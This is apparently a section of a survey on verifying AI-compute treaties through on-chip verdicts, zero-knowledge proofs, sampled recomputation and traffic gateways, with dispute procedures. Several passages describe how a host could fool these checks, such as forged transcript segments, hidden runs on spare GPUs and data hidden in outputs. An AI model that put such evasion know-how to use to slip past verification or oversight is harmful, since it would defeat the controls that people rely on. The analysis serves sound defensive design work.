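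A verifier that can see how long a check takes could infer something about the size of the compute graph, since larger graphs take longer to analyse. Constant-time checks prevent this, as does holding each result until a fixed weekly deadline. The host may still need constant-time checks to protect against other users of its machines. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated leaks between users who share a multi-GPU machine, and Ansari points to repeated flaws of this kind in SGX, Intel's older TEE.

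### Leakage budgets and noise

A treaty could also set a leakage budget, a maximum number of bits that may leave a site in a year. Fifty-two weekly verdicts sent at scheduled times, each a pass, a fail or nothing, can reveal at most 82 bits. If each verdict could arrive at any minute of its week, the limit would be about 740 bits. The budget would also have to cover the signatures.

Differential privacy, a more formal approach, adds randomness so that changing one secret input can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means better protection. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a study of how to pay advisers for honest reports, explains that such a guarantee has to come from the design, because tests can show that a system leaks at least a certain amount but not that it leaks no more. The limits for individual answers also add up to a limit for the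 whole series, which a stream of verdicts requires. No published work appears to have applied differential privacy or a leakage budget to on-chip verdicts.

A simple calculation suggests that noise would suit the verdicts themselves badly. If a device reverses its answer with probability q, then

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^ε).

Reversing 5% of answers gives an ε of about 2.9 for each one, or 153 over a year of weekly verdicts, which is almost no protection. To keep the yearly total at 1, the device would have to reverse 49.5% of its answers, which would make them almost random. Adding noise to supporting information, such as the number of chips under repair, would do less harm.

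The host would also need evidence that the safeguards work. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* points out that attestation can't show that the code enforced the right disclosure policy. Both states would therefore have to study the disclosure rules as carefully as the compliance check.

### How late can a verdict be?

Slower and coarser answers protect the host, but they give a violator more time. The longest wait before the verifier learns of a violation is the interval between verdicts plus any delay in releasing them. The table shows how much work ten thousand H100s could do in that time at the rate assumed earlier.

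| Schedule | Longest wait | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, released at once | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Weekly, released after 30 days | 37 days | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Quarterly, released at once | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Quarterly, released after 30 days | 120 days | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the first schedule is certain to alert the verifier before a host could complete a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 29 days. Delay matters less if the hardware can block violations, because the verdict then only confirms that the block worked. States that object to hardware that blocks violations would therefore have to accept either more frequent verdicts or a greater risk of learning about a violation too late.

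The right frequency of verdicts is partly a political question. War on the Rocks compares it to the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

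## Could cryptographic proofs or repeated computation replace trusted chips?

A verdict is only as believable as the hardware that signs it, and the host keeps that hardware in its own building. Researchers have proposed methods that need less trust in chips. The host could prove mathematically that it did the work it declared, the verifier could have samples of that work rerun, or both states could record network traffic entering and leaving the data centre and check it later. These methods mostly test what the host has declared, and showing that the host did nothing else is much harder.

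### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose a company wants to prove that a particular model wrote a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the parts that most such proofs share. In outline, the company would:

1. Publish a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash.
2. Run the model and keep every intermediate number.
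3. Express the computation as equations. A matrix multiplication becomes sums and products. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the company uses a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
4. Answer random questions about the equations. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.
5. Mask the answers with random numbers, so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

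In practice, the company derives the questions by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can produce the whole proof alone and send it as one file.

Checking takes little computation because the questions are random. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called the sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the host has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they total 17. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy produces these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

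1. The host adds the two values of y together and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, for which g gives 18. The host sends h(y) = f(10, y) = −7 + 32y, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 18.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which h gives 121. The host must now show that its committed numbers also give f(10, 4) = 121.

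If the host had claimed a total of 18, it would have needed to send a false line in the first step, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x chosen from billions of possibilities would almost certainly give a value that fails the final check against the committed numbers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

The host still has to process every term, so proving is slow. Xia and colleagues point out that accelerators are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers of up to 256 bits. Proofs must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fitted on a single 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processed one layer at a time.

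A proof of training works in the same way, but the equations also have to cover the backward pass and the weight update. Each step starts from the commitment to the weights that the previous step produced. If the first step began with random weights and the host proved every step, the verifier would know how many steps produced the final model and how large they were, which would be enough to check a cap on the operations in that run.

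### The gap to a frontier run

Proofs of inference became much faster in 2026. In November, the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the weights of the model it checks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100, using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

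In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another new system that proves every token of a longer reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a developer who used it with secret weights would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

Proofs of training are much further behind. VeriLoRA proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one step of ordinary training for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The paper's own system avoids this problem by proving only a finished model's test score.

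| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Time compared with the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference, hiding the weights | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | 1,024 tokens in about 9 seconds | 72–94 times |
| Sable | Inference, not zero-knowledge | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 4 minutes | About 1,000 times |
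| zkLLMPoT | A test score, with only the main operations timed | 13 billion | 512 tokens in 131 seconds | Not reported |

The systems ran on different hardware, and the comparisons in the last column use different baselines, so small differences between them mean little. They still allow a rough estimate of how much computation a frontier proof would take. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) quotes an estimate by Baker and colleagues that puts the overhead for training at around 500,000 times. The table applies that figure and two lower ones to the 29-day run on ten thousand H100s.

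| Assumed overhead | H100s needed to finish the proof in 29 days | Time on the original ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 72 times, as for FlashProve's inference | 720,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 times, as for a fine-tuning step | 10 million | 79 years |
| 500,000 times, the estimate for training | 5 billion | 40,000 years |

Ten million chips would be about half of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Even the lowest estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that proving training is as efficient as proving inference. A complete proof of a frontier training run is therefore infeasible for now, but proofs of inference are improving so quickly that this may change.

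Another obstacle is that FlashProve and Sable both prove computations by an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version that companies normally run. Solberg found that the integer version of one model chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such a gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants evidence of what the accelerators did.

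Proofs might work better for some narrower treaty rules. If the parties agreed that hosts could run only approved models, a host could attach proofs to a sample of its answers. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, so it can't yet do this for long conversations. It also doesn't hide the model's architecture. For a rule about dangerous capabilities, Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass.

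### What a proof leaves out

Like random re-execution, a proof covers only the computation the host has declared. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that a valid proof shows that a company possesses a record of compliant computation, but not which GPU did which work. A host with 11,000 H100s could use 10,000 for a permitted run and prove every step. The other 1,000 could meanwhile perform 10^24 FLOP on a secret run, and the proof would still be valid.

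To notice the missing thousand, the verifier would need to compare the proved work with measurements from all the host's accelerators. Even this comparison can fail. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a nominally large model contains weights so simple that running it takes hardly any computation. A host could fill its declared schedule with such a model and use the spare time for something else.

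### Shavit's protocol

The main alternative is to run part of the declared work again. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned this into a plan for monitoring training under international agreements, and much of the later work builds on it. The plan adapts proof of learning, a method by which developers can show that they trained a model themselves. It works as follows:

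1. As in the logging approach described earlier, firmware on each accelerator takes snapshots at random moments, here of the weights in the chip's memory. It stores their hashes where the host can't change them.
2. The host keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data in order, the settings, the random seed and regular copies of the full weights. It gives the verifier hashes of these.
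3. The verifier picks accelerators at random. Inspectors check each one's serial number, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the host has to produce the transcript that led to those weights.
5. In a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier's program picks pairs of successive saved weights. It starts from the first of each pair, repeats the training in between, and checks that the result is close to the second.
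6. If the transcript is genuine, the program checks it against the treaty's rules.

The snapshots connect the transcript to a physical chip, so the host can't leave a run out of its records. They have to be taken at random times because a host that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

Shavit also calculated that, for a host with 100,000 H100s, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and that the run continues to at least twice the legal limit, since weights saved below the limit wouldn't be evidence of a violation. A run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require 24,300 inspections a year because so few of the chips would have taken part. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of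 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The transcript check is the weakest part of the plan. If a host saved its weights every hour for 29 days, the transcript would have 696 segments. Rerunning seven random segments would take 1% of the run's compute and, if the host had invented 30% of the segments, would have a 92% chance of finding a false one. But a host might need to invent only one segment, by recording a real small run up to some point and then recording the weights of a much larger secret run as the next checkpoint. Seven random segments would have only a 1% chance of including the false one. A verifier could first check the segments where the weights changed most, but the host could then spread the change over many segments.

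Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning check, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. A treaty would need a stronger check because a state might be willing to use more computation to fake a training transcript than the original run took. Shavit suggests making the host commit to its data and settings before training starts, and requiring every run to begin from random weights generated by a known method.

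The plan doesn't remove the need for trusted hardware either. It depends on firmware to take the snapshots and on inspectors to find out whether anyone has tampered with the firmware. Shavit notes that a company couldn't prove it hadn't trained other models just by publishing hashed transcripts of its runs.

### Why the same run can give different numbers

Even if nobody cheats, a rerun may not match the original computation exactly. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves it at 100 million, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Accelerators divide long sums among many parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. In training, the small differences grow because each step starts from the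 result of the last one.

The verifier could allow for nondeterminism by accepting results that are close enough. *DiFR* (2025) does this for inference by having the verifier run the model again with the same random seed. Song reports that the method almost perfectly distinguished honest answers from those of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The verifier, or a facility acting for it, needs the weights to rerun the model.

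Any tolerance also lets the host hide data in its outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token after such a check. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Making the computation exactly repeatable would be safer. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already be identical bit for bit when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The slowdown could be far greater for very large models. When developers split individual layers among the accelerators in a server, the settings now available for exact repeatability reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and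 better software for this does not yet exist.

The states would also need somewhere to run the replay. Shavit's trusted cluster would have no connection to the outside world, and only the results of agreed tests would leave it. Both states would still have to trust its chips, but it would have far fewer of them than the host's data centres. A hundred H100s would take about 29 days to rerun 1% of the 29-day run, assuming that so small a cluster could reproduce the original calculations. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Tlaie Boria for confidential-computing facilities, in which the host would replay the chosen work under attestation, with controls on what leaves the building. They also suggest imitating an accelerator's exact rounding in software, which would let the states run the replay on other hardware.

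### Recording everything at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, to make it hard for a host to get the results of a secret workload out. The verifier receives only hashes, and the host stores the original data in case the verifier asks for it later.

An outgoing message would pass through the gateway in these stages:

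1. A filter overwrites the parts of the message's header that the host could have used to hide data. Where the new values must be unpredictable, it uses random numbers that both states generated together in advance.
2. The filter holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that its timing carries as little information as possible.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents.
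4. A device controlled by the host adjusts the timing of the hashes before they go to the verifier, in case the verifier's processor is trying to send a hidden signal.

Neither state has to trust the other's devices, because each can monitor them. An optical splitter is a passive component that divides the light in a fibre between two paths. One splitter gives the host a copy of every hash, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Another lets the verifier check that the host's timing device has not altered the hashes. Optical isolators stop either side from interfering by sending light back. The design therefore needs no processor that both states trust, so it would avoid the supply-chain problems of a shared guarantee processor.

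Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and challenges the host to produce the matching data. The host sends the data to the replay facility, which confirms the match and reruns the declared workload to check whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic there is.

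That is an impressive result for so few checks, but 0.1% can be a lot of data. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection running at full capacity carries about 32,000 terabytes in 30 days. A one-terabyte model hidden in that traffic would make up about 0.003% of it. If all the records were the same size, 3,200 challenges would have only about a 9% chance of finding part of the model. A 95% chance would require about 97,000 challenges.

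The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so somebody would have to monitor the building for hidden cables, radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply or as heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave this monitoring, the replay and the search for undeclared data centres to others. Their gateway also doesn't limit secret messages coming in or monitor traffic between servers inside the data centre, so a host could train a forbidden model there, keep it inside, and send out only short answers. The proposed remedy is to add taps between the servers.

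Nobody has built the gateway. A Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second the gateway would need to handle on one connection, though other researchers have built traffic filters that reach that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Some of the gateway's assumptions would hold in a data centre that both states had verified. Harack and colleagues describe one in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the report introduced "digital perimeters", which produce cryptographic commitments to all of a cluster's traffic. Inspectors from both states would have a better chance of finding hidden connections if they could examine the walls and wiring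 before the accelerators arrived than if the building already held the host's secrets.

### Four bases for belief

| Basis | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier learns | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip's design, maker and physical protection | The verdict, its timing and which devices signed it | About 10–13% slower training on eight protected GPUs | What happened on chips that don't report |
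| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | That the statement is true, and in some systems the architecture | About 40–100 times the work for inference and 1,000 for a fine-tuning step | Any computation outside the proof |
| Sampled recomputation | The replay facility and the record that links the transcript to the chips | Hashes and test results | The share of the work repeated, plus perhaps 2–8% to make training repeatable | Undeclared work, or a few false segments among many |
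| Network record | The monitoring of the building and the verifier's own parts of the gateway | Hashes and how many there are | Low according to its designers, but untested | Work whose results stay inside or leave by another route |

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust but take far too much computation for a whole training run. Recomputation is feasible, but it shifts the need for trust to a smaller facility and requires a record that the host can't rewrite. Either a trusted chip, as in Shavit's plan, or the gateway can supply that record.

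### Combining them

The most practical approach may be to combine regular chip verdicts with occasional replays. Each verdict would include hashes of the weights at the beginning and end of the period it covers. After receiving the verdicts, the verifier would choose a few periods, and the host would have to repeat the work from those periods in the replay facility. A separately written program there would count the operations again, which would expose a mistake in the guarantee processor's check.

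Other parts would catch other failures:

| Failure | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| The guarantee processor applies the rule incorrectly | Replay with a separately written program |
| The host forges verdicts with a stolen key | Gateway hashes that don't match the forged record |
| The host invents part of a training transcript | Replay, or a proof of the chosen steps |
| A secret model leaves the data centre | The gateway record |
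| A secret model stays inside | Chip counters, power measurements or taps between servers |
| The host trains at an undeclared site | None of these |

Replaying the computation can check a chip's verdict only if the chip and the snapshot hashes can't be compromised together. If the same chip signed both the verdict and the hashes, a host with the chip's key could forge both, and the replay would confirm a false history. Gateway hashes are a better check because the verifier's own equipment produces them.

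Replay could also make zero-knowledge proofs practical by limiting them to a small sample. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the original work, proving 0.01% of a run would add 10% to the run's computation. The host could then produce the proofs on its own machines, so the verifier would not have to trust a replay facility with the host's secrets. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further, with a method that commits to a record of the computation and opens only random paths through it. For a 7-billion-weight model, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. However, the faster method checks only the paths it opens, and its proofs were about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

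In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed checking an entire pre-training run by combining sampled proofs with a record of network traffic. The host would commit to its data, initial weights and architecture before starting. During training, its accelerators would hash intermediate results while the verifier's taps hashed the traffic between servers. The verifier would then pick steps at random, and the host would rerun them and prove that the results matched both sets of hashes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the estimated slowdown is 2% to 10%, not counting the work of producing the proofs. The researchers have not measured this at full scale, and they list 13 open problems. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between accelerators in the same server.

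## What happens when a verdict fails or is disputed?

A host that has complied with the treaty will still sometimes send the verifier a fail, or send nothing, because chips break, programs contain mistakes and sensors misfire. The verifier has to find out what caused a fail before treating it as evidence of cheating.

| Cause | What the verifier receives | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken hardware | Usually nothing | The failed part, or a normal answer after repair |
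| Software fault | A fail or nothing, often from many devices at once | A second check with a separately written program |
| Badly written treaty policy | A fail that repeats every time | A comparison of the policy with the treaty's text |
| False tamper alarm | Nothing, if the enclosure has erased its key | An inspection of the enclosure |
| Real breach | A fail, or nothing if the host withholds it | Logs and recomputation |
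| Manipulation by the verifier | A fail, or a signature that no longer checks out | Records of who revoked a certificate, signed an update or supplied a processor |

A pass or fail verdict alone can't distinguish these six explanations, because most of them can produce the same result. A verifier who saw the operation count, the program and the sensor readings would usually know what had gone wrong, but the host wanted to keep those details secret.

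The device could add a short code to each fail verdict, with one value for an exceeded count and another for a triggered sensor. That would help an honest host fix the problem faster, but a host that had compromised the device could send whichever code looked least suspicious. Baker and colleagues would let compliance tests output more than a yes or no when the parties need more clarity. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data.

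### Fifty-four interruptions a day

Meta's Llama 3 run, with its 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, gives an idea of how often honest hardware fails. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have

466 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 54 a day,

or one every 27 minutes. This includes planned maintenance, so it is slightly higher than the 48 a day implied by the earlier estimate of 336 unexpected failures a week. Not every interruption would stop a guarantee processor from answering, but the processor, its sensors and its enclosure would add faults of their own. Petrie and Aarne require false positives to be rare, both in tamper detection and in the compliance check, but their list of requirements doesn't say how rare.

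If every missing answer counted as a violation, this host would face almost 20,000 accusations a year. Each would also involve very little computation, since one H100 missing for a week could perform 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a 40,000th of a 10^25 FLOP cap. A threshold for concern should therefore depend on how much computation all the missing chips could have done together.

Scher and Thiergart describe an argument that could supply such a threshold. The data centre would show that, after its verified work, too few chip-hours remained for a violation. At the rate assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the 876 million that 100,000 chips provide in a year. The IAEA uses a similar threshold for plutonium, a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

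How close an honest host would come to the limit depends on how quickly it repairs its chips. The table assumes that each of the 54 daily interruptions stops one chip from reporting until somebody fixes or replaces it.

| Time to repair | Chips missing at any moment | What they could do in a year if they were secretly working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 54 | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1 week | 378 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
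| 2 weeks | 756 | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1,620 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

If repairs take a day, the verifier could ignore ordinary failures, but if they take a month, the missing chips could complete two 10^25 FLOP runs a year. A treaty could set a repair deadline or require the host to hand over the chips it says are broken. Allowing a fixed percentage of chips to be missing would not work for hosts of every size, because at a site with a million chips, even one-day repairs would leave 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for.

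The verifier would also want to watch for sudden changes. If failures were independent, a site that averaged 54 a day would exceed 76 less than once a year, so 80 missing answers in a day would justify asking the host for an explanation. The cause might still be innocent, since a power cut or a faulty update can stop hundreds of chips at once. A host could stay below the limit by withdrawing ten working chips a day. The daily count would rise only to 64, but after 100 days the host would have withdrawn 1,000 chips, and only the running total of chip-hours would show it.

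Some chips may disappear, and a government could lose track of chips on purpose and still have a plausible excuse. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". If the chips needed operating licences, the parties could verifiably refuse to renew the licences of those reported lost, and an honest host would lose nothing by agreeing to this.

### Steps for resolving a dispute

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate one site or group of employees more closely, or use more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases it can demand a pause, and the enforcing states can impose partial penalties. This list isn't specific to on-chip verdicts, but it can be combined with other proposals into a procedure in which the host generally gives up more secrecy at each step.

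| Step | What outsiders learn | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attestation | Whether the device now answers with approved software | Inferred from ordinary attestation |
| Rerun the check on the same records | Whether the fail repeats | Inferred |
| Show a harmless workload that triggers the same fail | That the check can make this mistake | Petrie and Aarne, for automatic scanning |
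| Open sealed logs to a small agreed group | The code and settings, and perhaps some data | Petrie and Aarne; Baker and colleagues |
| Recompute the work in a neutral facility | Whether the host's record is true | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspect the enclosure | Signs of tampering, and the layout of the site | Petrie and Aarne |
| Refer the matter to a political body | Whatever the parties submit | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |

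The order is also an inference, and the parties could change it to suit the case. If a tamper sensor has triggered, inspectors should examine the enclosure early, because the inspection reveals almost nothing about the model.

Repeating the attestation and the check would probably clear up most hardware faults. If the host presents a harmless workload that fails the check, this shows that false alarms are possible but not that the disputed alarm was false, because the host could have run a forbidden job and afterwards found a harmless one that fails in the same way. When logs have to be opened, Baker and colleagues would first have them read by the host's most relevant employees, who may already have access through a whistleblower programme. The verifier's staff would read the code only as a last resort, since that would give up confidentiality.

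Technical checks would not resolve every dispute. Suppose the FLOP log records a run at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the host's engineers put it at 9 × 10^24 because the log includes earlier inference that they say the treaty excludes. Replaying the work would confirm both numbers, and only the parties could settle what the treaty means.

Partial penalties are meant for a host that splits one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. If ten incidents each had an independent 20% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one was a violation would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, even though no single incident would justify a full penalty.

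### How earlier treaties handled disputes

In a 1985 study of verification quoted by Baker and colleagues, Krass considered continuous consultation in a commission of experts perhaps the most important form of cooperation. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, had such a body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It met in private, normally twice a year, and could settle practical details without reopening the treaty.

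The commission had less success with Russia's complaint that it could not confirm the United States had converted some submarine missile tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. Years of discussion did not settle the matter. In November 2022 Russia called off a session shortly before it was due to open. A few months later it suspended its participation in the treaty, leaving the two-member commission unable to act.

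Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence and loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing.

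Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have preferred to request clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days, instead of demanding a challenge inspection. In October 2021, 45 of them asked Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia answered within the deadline, partly with questions of its own, and the dispute continued.

The IAEA deals with many anomalies by measuring again. According to Baker and colleagues, a common response is to redo the inventory of the whole facility, which is slow and expensive. Measuring again also depends on the state's cooperation. In 1992, the agency's samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of the plutonium it had separated. The next year, North Korea refused a special inspection of two further sites, and the agency's board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The inspectors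 had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they never established how much plutonium was missing.

### Dispute rules in a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adapts the procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention:

1. A state notifies the other government of its concern and informs the agreement's Executive Council.
2. The other government acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
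3. If that doesn't resolve the issue, the first state can ask the council for help and request a challenge inspection.
4. If the council approves, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes.

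A commentary on a related version of the draft, *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, explains that the deadline is five days instead of ten because digital developments move quickly, and adds that even five may be too long. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the rate assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s would reach that threshold in 2.9 days, before the host's explanation was due. The deadlines for clarification and access total six days, enough time for about 4,800 H100s to reach it.

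A precautionary pause would close this gap, because the host would have to switch off the suspect clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues warn that the economic cost could be high. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price they assume in a separate calculation, pausing 100,000 chips for six days would cost about $29 million. A rival could impose this cost repeatedly by making doubtful complaints. A treaty that allows pauses would therefore need to limit their number, much as the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

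The council is the more serious weakness. Its first members would be the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs their consensus. As written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which no state can do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To compensate, the draft lets a state take protective actions on credible evidence, and the council reviews them afterwards. The draft's short deadlines are meant to produce a ruling before anyone acts, but according to the commentary, no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

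The draft's rules on information would also discourage an honest host from disclosing much. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the agreement's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese company that opened its logs to the technical body would in effect be showing them to the United States.

### Should the chip stop by itself?

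An advantage of automatic consequences is that the disputed run stays paused while the parties argue about the verdict. No government has to be willing to punish a powerful rival. Aarne and Petrie add that one defection would be less likely to set off a race, because a state could not easily abandon rules enforced by its own chips. Automatic rules would matter most if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking them for a few hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario plausible in 2025.

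The best argument for using verdicts only to inform governments is that governments can recognise a mistake. If every missing answer automatically stopped the whole site, a site with 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes. A badly written policy, if enforced automatically, would stop permitted work everywhere at once.

Aarne and Petrie also think reporting would probably make a treaty more stable than automatic rules would. If one state secretly learned to bypass automatic rules, everyone else's chips would stay restricted while that state built up a lead. If the chips only reported, the other states could respond as soon as they noticed.

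They model this as a race between two blocs, and a simplified version shows why the size of the lead matters. Let the existing balance of power be worth 1 to each bloc and winning the race be worth V, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If the first to defect wins with probability w, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability c, defecting pays only if

(1 − c) × w × V > 1.

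With V at 1.5 and w at 75%, defecting is not worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%, which is close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie calculate. If automatic rules held the other side back and raised w to 90%, that threshold would rise to 26%. If a quick response limited w to 60%, defecting would not be worthwhile even with no risk of catastrophe.

This favours reporting, as long as the other side notices the defection quickly. The two approaches can also be combined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the training of especially dangerous models, while states share verifiable test results for other powerful ones. A treaty could similarly let the hardware halt a single disputed run and leave all lasting penalties to governments.

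### How much doubt is acceptable?

Technical evidence can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls adequate verification a political settlement. Instruments' detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable positions, but politicians choose a position within that range. In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven, and neither number came from seismologists.

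Daley's other example from the test-ban debates is muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard such a test would be to carry out. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

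A threshold for missing chips would lead to the same argument. The verifier can calculate that 6.9 million unverified chip-hours are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but that calculation doesn't determine whether it should start asking questions at one million or five million.

Daley expects these disagreements to get worse. A host that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

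To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that a jointly trusted panel test possible ways of cheating, using threat models agreed in advance and having its results independently replicated. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep sensitive methods secret. The parties would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. Daley acknowledges that politics would still play a part. But states may find it easier to agree on thresholds before they know which of them will be accused first.

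### Who has to prove what?

In a dispute over a verdict, the host holds most of the evidence and has legitimate reasons to keep it secret. If the verifier had to prove a violation, the host could win by disclosing nothing, but if the host had to prove its innocence, the verifier could extract secrets by making accusations. The verifier's evidence may be secret too, since an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of a suspicious run.

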